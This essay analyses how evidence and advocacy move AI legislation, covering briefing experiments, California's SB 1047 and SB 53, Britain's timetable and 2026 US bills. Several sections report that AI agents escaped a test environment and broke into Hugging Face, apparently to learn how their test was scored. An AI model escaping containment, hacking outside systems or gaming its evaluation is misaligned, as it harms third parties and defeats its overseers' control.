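In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, Zelizer used data from two years of briefings to estimate that a cue from a briefed officemate was nearly 80 percent as effective as a briefing. If a briefing raises a legislator's support for a bill by 5 points, the officemate's support rises by about 4. Cues mattered for bills that reached the floor but not for those that failed in committee, which suggests that legislators ask a colleague only when they have to vote. Zelizer adds that cues tend to reinforce information from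 other sources rather than replace it.

A count of meetings could therefore understate the effect of briefings. But Zelizer studied people who shared an office and generally got along, so the study doesn't show whether a member of Congress who worries about superintelligence influences colleagues in other offices.

### Does it matter who does the briefing?

In the second year, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some members, while a legislative staffer gave the same information to others. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports that the staffer's briefings increased support but the campaigner's did not, although he knew many legislators and met 22 of the 24 assigned to him. The paper suggests that legislators find nonpartisan staff more credible than outside advocates.

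That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (Zelizer, 2018) gives estimates for that year with and without adjustment for differences between bills and between legislators. The adjustment matters because the staffer's briefings covered two popular bills unusually often by chance.

| Source of information | Unadjusted effect (points) | Adjusted effect (points) | Standard error of adjusted effect |
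|---|---|---|---|
| Staffer | 16.7 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Officemate of someone the staffer briefed | 18.0 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Campaigner | 1.4 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Officemate of someone the campaigner briefed | 5.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

An effect usually has to be about twice its standard error for chance to be an unlikely explanation. After adjustment, only the second row passes that test. The staffer's and the campaigner's own briefings differ by 3.7 points, and chance would often produce a gap that large. The staffer's result is still believable because it is close to the first year's, but the campaigner may have had a similar effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

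Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments in a Northeastern state, where lobbyists for colleges and universities emailed about 200 legislators at a time and asked them to support education funding on Twitter. In the first two, the lobbyist sent a research report to some of the legislators, chosen at random, which made no visible difference. In the third, no legislators tweeted, whether or not the lobbyist had written to them. These experiments provide little evidence about briefings, since legislators can easily ignore an email and very few tweeted in any group.

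Where lobbyists meet staffers may also matter. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking staffers to dinner but not by meeting them in the capitol building.

ControlAI's briefers are outsiders with a cause, like the campaigner, while an adviser in a revived Office of Technology Assessment would be more like the staffer. Privately funded fellows fall in between, because they work inside an office but are paid by a donor. If insiders are more credible, spending money on technical staff would change more minds than spending the same amount on advocates. The experiments make this plausible but don't establish it.

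### Messages from constituents

Unlike lobbyists, constituents have a vote in the legislator's district. A former member of Congress writes in The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* that his briefing memos before a vote usually included a count of constituents' emails and calls. His staff could fairly easily tell real messages from mass-produced ones.

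There is little experimental evidence that such messages change legislators' positions. Camp and colleagues report that Yan (2020) found no effect when an interest group's own staff phoned state legislators, but some evidence that calls from constituents persuaded them. This fits ControlAI's experience only loosely, since emails from its subscribers produced very few signatures. Calling takes more effort than sending an email someone else has drafted, so legislators may take a call as a sign that the constituent cares.

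AI makes that effort harder to judge. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) describes an experiment in which Cornell University researchers sent over 32,000 messages to about 7,000 state legislators. GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, wrote some of the messages, and people wrote the rest. Legislators answered 15.4 percent of the AI-written messages and 17.3 percent of the others. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so the difference has probably shrunk. A reply doesn't mean the legislator agrees, and the experiment did not measure votes.

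If legislators can't tell who wrote a message, they may start to discount all messages, including honest ones from people who fear AI. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) begins to study such indirect effects. There are few other experiments on AI and officials from the past two years, and none appears to have tested how legislators respond to a warning about loss of control over AI.

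### Mayors who learned about a cheap policy

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with a national association of municipalities at its 2016 convention for mayors. They randomly invited 881 mayors to a 45-minute session and left 937 uninvited. The presenter described letters that remind people to pay their taxes and summarised randomised trials showing that they work. Fifteen to 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in both groups of municipalities whether they were sending such letters.

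About 334 of the invited mayors (37.9 percent) attended. In the uninvited group, 32 percent of municipalities used the letters. Attending raised the chance that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points, which amounts to about 33 additional municipalities.

Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation from a trusted organisation might have persuaded the mayors just as well without the evidence. The mayors also received template letters, so they could act without writing anything. Congressional staffers who ask advocates for draft legislation want the same kind of help.

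In a second experiment, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would help in their own municipality. They were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn what a study had found. Those who saw the result generally moved their estimates towards it, and they gave more weight to larger studies. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

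### How officials weigh uncertain findings

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested whether officials revise their estimates by the right amount after seeing new evidence. They recruited government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, where 162 of 526 eligible attendees completed the survey. Each person estimated the effect of a development programme, saw a new result and then estimated the effect again.

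They compared the answers with a standard rule for learning from evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate), where k = v₀ / (v₀ + v₁).

Here v₀ is the variance of the person's old estimate, a measure of how unsure they were, and v₁ is the variance of the new result. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 3 points and a study finds 5. If her estimate and the study's result have the same variance, k is ½ and she should raise her estimate to 4. If the study's variance is three times hers, k is ¼ and she should raise it only to 3.5.

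Participants didn't distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results. They also changed their estimates more when a result was better than they had expected than when it was worse. Together, these errors could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than the rule implies. Participants were also too confident, with ranges 31 percent narrower than they should have been. Researchers made these errors about as much as officials did. Participants judged precision better when Vivalt and Coville showed them the size of the study instead of a confidence interval.

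Warnings about AI are much less precise than the information in these studies. A legislator who hears that researchers see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe may treat the number as a measurement and not realise how widely researchers' estimates differ. Telling her how much they differ might help, but nobody has tested that on legislators.

### From reminder letters to AI rules

A tax reminder letter costs little, several randomised trials support it, and hardly anyone objects to it. A mayor can also introduce one without asking a legislature. Strict AI regulation has none of these advantages. It could cost companies billions of dollars, and they would lobby against it. A legislator who is convinced it is needed would still have to win a majority. Researchers also can't run a trial to test whether a law prevents a loss of control over AI, because no such loss has ever happened.

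The veterans' bills are a closer comparison because legislators had to take a public position. The bills also had real costs, and business groups opposed at least one of them in the second year. But Zelizer deliberately chose a subject with broad support, no veterans' group lobbied the legislature, and members had few staff. He doubts that a one-page report would change US senators' minds about a well-known, divisive issue such as health insurance reform. In 2021, AI was probably more like the veterans' bills than it is after the break-ins of summer 2026, by which time many legislators had taken a side.

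The findings should therefore apply better to some AI policies than others. A rule that developers report serious incidents is fairly cheap and resembles existing rules in aviation, so a clear briefing with a draft text might persuade legislators who hadn't thought of it. A briefing is less likely to win support for a ban on superintelligence, because a legislator who opposes one may already understand the argument and think that the risk is too small or that a ban would give up too much.

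Experiments on attention probably transfer best, because opening an email requires no commitment. But they are the least useful to someone who wants a law passed.

### A trial with cosponsorship as the outcome

A better test would take place in American state legislatures, where there are enough members and enough AI bills. In each state, researchers would pick one bill on technical AI risk and randomly choose which members to invite to a briefing. Members who share an office suite would be assigned to the same group, so that invited members could not influence uninvited suitemates. Researchers would then check whether each member had cosponsored the bill by the end of the session. Cosponsorship is public, so they could include even members who refused to meet.

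Suppose that 8 percent of members would cosponsor the bill without a briefing and 13 percent with one, as in Zelizer's experiment. If everyone invited to a briefing accepted, the trial would need about 590 members in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If only half accepted, the difference between the groups would shrink to 2.5 percentage points, and each group would need about 2,100 members. The trial would then involve 4,200 of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators and require about 1,050 meetings. Ten or eleven people working at the pace of ControlAI's employee in Canada could hold those meetings in about nine months.

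Congress is too small for a trial to reliably detect small effects. Even if all 535 members agreed to meet and were split evenly into two groups, a trial could reliably detect an increase from 8 percent only if the rate rose to at least about 16 percent.

Zelizer needed far fewer people because he briefed each member on several bills and used the remaining bills for comparison. That works for veterans' bills, since a member who learns about scholarships learns little about income tax. But a member who hears how AI agents broke into outside companies may view every AI bill differently, including those in the comparison group.

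Researchers should also record votes, but not rely on them, because most of the veterans' bills that reached the floor passed without opposition. Committee votes would help, since most bills fail in committee. If the first trial found an effect, a second could compare the effects of the same briefing when it comes from a university scientist, a legislative staffer or an advocacy group.

A trial like this could change the law. Zelizer got approval from party leaders and the bills' sponsors, and kept to bipartisan subjects partly to avoid doing harm. Researchers who study a contested AI bill would need the same approval. They should also include the best arguments against the bill in every briefing, which would show whether legislators still support the bill after hearing them.

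## From concern to law

A bill can have many supporters and still never get a vote. John Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied why governments take up some subjects and ignore others. In the late 1970s he collected 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy. He published his conclusions in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984).

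### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix, often after a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and get used to each other's ideas, sometimes for years before anyone in power is interested. In the politics stream, elections, public opinion and organised interests make leaders more or less willing to act. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, a "policy window" opens. It usually closes soon, so advocates need a proposal ready beforehand.

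Kingdon also found that presidents and party leaders mostly decide which subjects get attention, while academics, staffers and officials have more influence over the policy options considered. If that holds for AI, researchers should find it easier to shape the contents of a bill than to get a legislature to consider one.

The theory is hard to test because once a law has passed, anyone can find a problem, a proposal and favorable political conditions that came before it. Cases where one of the three was missing are more informative.

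### California's veto and the law that followed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047. It covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similarly severe harm, be able to shut their models down, and pay for a yearly outside audit.

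Prominent researchers publicly disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, while Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed it. Li argued that it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, which would discourage them from releasing models openly.

Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Because researchers were split, he could side with respected scientists whatever he decided. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, so the scientists' disagreement may not have been decisive.

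Newsom then asked Li and two others, the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes and the former state supreme court judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to lead an expert report on the most capable models. Bommasani, who wants NeurIPS to lead scientific consensus on AI, helped to write it. After the report came out in June 2025, Wiener expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow many of its recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

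| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Expert report | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans | Required | Recommended | Required of large developers |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Recommended | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Included | Recommended | Included, mainly for staff who work on severe risks |
| Outside evaluation | Yearly audits | Recommended, with legal protection for independent researchers | Developers only disclose how they use outside evaluators |
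| Deciding who is covered | Computing and cost | Advised against relying on computing alone | Computing, with the main duties limited to developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | Included | Not recommended | Left out |

The law adopted three of the report's main recommendations almost unchanged but left out most of what it recommended on outside evaluation. All three had already been in SB 1047, and the first version of SB 53 protected whistleblowers before the report was finished, so the report supplied few new ideas. It helped to separate the parts of SB 1047 that produce information from those that make developers responsible for preventing harm, and it gave the information provisions the backing of experts, including a leading opponent of SB 1047.

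Companies also changed their positions. Anthropic had given SB 1047 only qualified support but endorsed SB 53. SB 53 was the weaker bill, which probably explains much of that change. Nobody can therefore cleanly separate the report's effect from the effect of reduced opposition.

Kingdon's theory fits this case fairly well, except that no disaster made the problem more urgent between the veto and the signature. The biggest change was to the proposal. California could therefore pass a law on technical AI risk without a major incident, but only a modest law.

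Other states have used it as a starting point. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new rules. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed a similar law with the same thresholds for computing and revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate.

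### Britain, where the government controls the timetable

In its 2024 manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and it won a large majority that July. There was also a campaign with draft legislation, and by May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had declared their concern by signing ControlAI's statement. Yet the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI.

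The government decides what the House of Commons debates on most days. Ministers choose which bills to put in the legislative programme, and their majority can usually pass them. Other MPs' bills have priority on only 13 Fridays a session. Opponents can keep talking until time runs out unless supporters win a vote to end the debate, which requires at least 100 MPs in favour. Just over 70 parliamentarians asked the prime minister in September to back a ban on superintelligence, and some of them sit in the House of Lords, so they could not have ended a debate by themselves.

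MPs can also try to amend a government bill, as Alex Sobel and his colleagues did when they proposed letting ministers shut down data centres. But the amendment has to fit the subject of the bill, and the government can tell its own MPs to vote against it.

In Kingdon's terms, Britain had a recognised problem and a proposal but lacked favourable politics. That is accurate but explains little, because in Britain the politics stream is largely what a few ministers want. Kingdon developed his theory in Washington, where a committee chair or a group of senators can advance a bill against the president's wishes. Britain's government has also been trying to attract AI investment, which gives ministers a reason to avoid rules that companies dislike, though the government hasn't given this as the reason there is no bill.

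### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic reported a similar incident in one of its own tests.

Two House bills followed on 23 July. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes both. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to be able to stop their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. Bengio and colleagues use the term for a much narrower set of cases.

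The bill is surprisingly narrow in another respect. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents started their attack inside a test, using a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not apply to the kind of incident that drew attention to it. The bill also covers a system only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If each new model counts as a separate system, it would be exempt when it first goes on sale, which is when people know least about it.

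The other bill, the FRONTIER Act by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits and report incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties in several areas.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills since the start of summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. On 16 September, the House did pass a bill on who should pay for the extra power grid capacity that data centres need, by 417 votes to 3, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked it. Members could agree far more easily about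 electricity bills, which their constituents pay every month, than about runaway AI.

Senate Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in court. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September.

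### The accord, the election and the stronger bills

President Trump chose a voluntary accord, which he signed with technology executives on 29 September. It relies mainly on companies' own controls and on internal and external auditors. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by early December the White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Auditors could find problems without any new law, but companies can leave the accord without breaking the law. The accord could also weaken the case for legislation by letting politicians say they have already acted.

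On 3 November Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that 56 percent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters approved more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. Because the poll question combined AI with data centres, the result can't show how many voters were thinking about losing control of AI rather than about their electricity bills.

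Stronger proposals soon followed. Trahan announced on 19 November that her revised FRONTIER Act would let states keep stricter laws. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name). Their bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. They consider the bill's biggest problem to be that most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

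On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own proposals. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists them:

- Developers would assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee.
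- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- They would have to meet set safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Amodei rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, answered that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control. The bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders would be hard to apply. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would already count as superintelligent.

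| Proposal | Main provision | Status by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Government can order a shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee; Lieu wants a vote this year |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports | Introduced in July; Trahan has revised it, and Obernolte has not joined her version |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Introduced in both chambers in September |
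| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill | Duty to guard against catastrophic risk | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before release | Announced for introduction on 3 December |
| Restrictions on chip exports to China | Fewer advanced chips for Chinese developers | Under negotiation as part of the annual defence bill |

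Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to start again. The chip restrictions have the best chance of passing before then because they could be added to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. They don't require American developers to make their models safer, although a longer lead over China might make it easier for them to slow down.

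Kingdon's theory explains the timing of many of these bills. It is less useful for predicting whether they will pass, because he was mainly explaining how subjects reach the agenda. His assumption that problems, proposals and politics develop in largely separate streams also fits AI badly, because AI companies caused the incidents that drew attention to the problem, they write proposals to solve it, and people in the industry pay for election campaigns.

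### China, the president and industry money

The most common argument against regulation in Washington is competition with China. In September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Losing that race could be dangerous too, particularly if a hostile government gained a military advantage. But the argument is much stronger against a long pause than against requiring companies to report incidents, which takes little staff time.

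Trump holds a similar view and can veto any bill. The votes needed to pass a bill, and to override a veto if every member votes, are as follows.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Finding four Republican senators looks feasible, since several have already called for action. Finding 11, along with 31 House members willing to defy the president, would be much harder. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin suggests adding measures to bills that a president can't easily veto, such as those funding the government. He thinks money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be an obvious candidate. This could work for small provisions,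 but negotiators would probably drop a licensing system for AI first.

Leading the Future, an industry network of political action committees, also started in 2025 with over $100 million from backers including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* reports that such groups are spending record amounts against state candidates who favour tougher rules. Democratic legislators from seven states formed the group chat to compare what lobbyists told them. Alex Bores, who founded it, and his co-sponsor removed a weakened section on outside audits from New York's bill, partly because the other legislators in the chat feared lobbyists would use it to limit audit rules in other states.

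But well-funded lobbying doesn't always succeed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House opposed, later beat a sitting senator from his own party with 69.5 percent of the vote. These examples can't show how much lobbying matters overall, because bills that lobbyists stop before anyone introduces them go unrecorded.

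### How AI could become a partisan issue

*How new issues become polarized* examines why AI legislation in American states was mostly bipartisan at first. It draws on a survey emailed to 7,355 legislators in late 2021, which 129 offices in 44 states answered, and on four debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

They identify four things that can turn a new subject into a party dispute:

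- People define the problem in ways that match existing party disagreements, for example as one of racial justice in policing.
- They propose strict regulation, which the parties already disagree about, instead of a study or a task force.
- The people who campaign for a bill are associated with one party.
- The bill becomes part of an area, such as criminal justice, where the parties have fixed positions.

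Early sponsors avoided these triggers partly by relying on academics, whom both parties found credible, and by placing AI in less contentious policy areas. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more organised and legislators moved from mild measures to strict ones.

The survey is weak evidence on how far the parties agreed. Only about 2 percent of offices answered, and those that did may have been unusually interested in AI. If the 129 respondents were split evenly between the parties, a gap of up to about 17 percentage points on a yes-or-no question could easily be due to chance. The case studies also cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any that partisan conflict blocked, and all of the data predates ChatGPT.

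Still, events in Congress fit the second trigger. Republicans and Democrats wrote the original FRONTIER Act together, but the stronger revision has so far lost its main Republican. The MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, has no Republican sponsor, and the SAFE AI Act has one. But Democrats also need fewer Republican votes after the election, which could partly explain the low Republican support.

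The public is less divided. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. Each party is also split. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI, while Johnson warned against panic. Some Democrats want a ban, while others would settle for incident reports. Researchers who want to keep the subject bipartisan might do better to testify about what they have measured than to campaign with one party's candidates.

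### The case against acting early

Opponents argue that safety rules help large companies by raising costs for everyone. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that audits, lawyers and reporting cost $10 million a year. That would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but a quarter of revenue for a start-up with $40 million. Investors might then decide not to fund smaller competitors.

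Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting smaller developers. Under a $500 million revenue threshold like California's, the same costs would be at most 2 percent of a covered company's revenue. But the exemption would also apply to a start-up with rich investors and no revenue, which could train a very dangerous model.

A second objection is that rules delay useful work. Waiting two or three months before each new generation of models could delay a medical discovery those models would have helped to make, harming patients who need it. Supporters reply that companies can make up for a delay later but might not be able to undo a loss of control.

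Companies also complain about following different rules in every state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But roughly $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster use of AI, so the estimate depends mostly on the group's assumptions about growth. Inconsistent rules do impose real costs on companies that operate nationwide, but a uniform national standard could still be strict.

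Opponents' arguments are strongest against licensing and bans, where a mistake could stop useful products or leave the market to a few approved companies. They are much weaker against the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend, such as incident reporting, especially if small developers are exempt.

### What the warnings changed

Researchers and other specialists had proposals ready before the break-in. The FRONTIER Act grew out of an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described on 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Warner had already proposed that the National Security Agency test powerful models before release. When Obernolte announced the FRONTIER Act, he said that AI was advancing rapidly and that developers needed clear rules, but his remarks quoted in Ripon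 Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) don't mention Hugging Face. The break-in can't have produced the bill's main ideas, though it probably helped to get them noticed.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September visibly affected what politicians said. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days. The resignation put off at least one member, a senior Democrat on a House committee, who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

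But Coxon spoke seven weeks after the break-in, to politicians who had just learned that AI agents could escape a test. The same post might have attracted much less attention in June. Hinton also briefed lawmakers privately during these months, and the effect of those briefings is even harder to trace.

The sponsors' own statements are the best clue to what moved them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff of California writes that he had been hearing about an existential threat "for years", and cites both experts' warnings and developers' loss of control over rogue agents as reasons for Congress to act. He introduced his MONITOR Act less than three months later. This suggests that years of warnings had made him receptive but had not led him to propose a law this strong, and that the incidents made it more urgent. Beyer likewise cited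 "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts" when he and his colleagues released their outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Such statements are only moderately good evidence, because politicians have reasons to cite experts whatever actually moved them.

Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how much either would have achieved alone. Britain's experience suggests that even both together may not produce a bill if the people who control the legislative timetable don't want one.

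The election's effect is easier to identify. It changed who will chair committees and decide which bills get a vote. It may also explain why the leading bills now leave stricter state laws in place, whereas the June draft would have suspended them for three years. But Trahan was already under pressure on this point in June, when over 200 state legislators, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the suspension.

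Company support probably mattered most for the details of legislation. The day after Amodei called in September for slower progress, Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside those companies. But companies can also use their influence to weaken a bill. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The editor of Transformer argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November proposals included a government power to block unsafe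 models.
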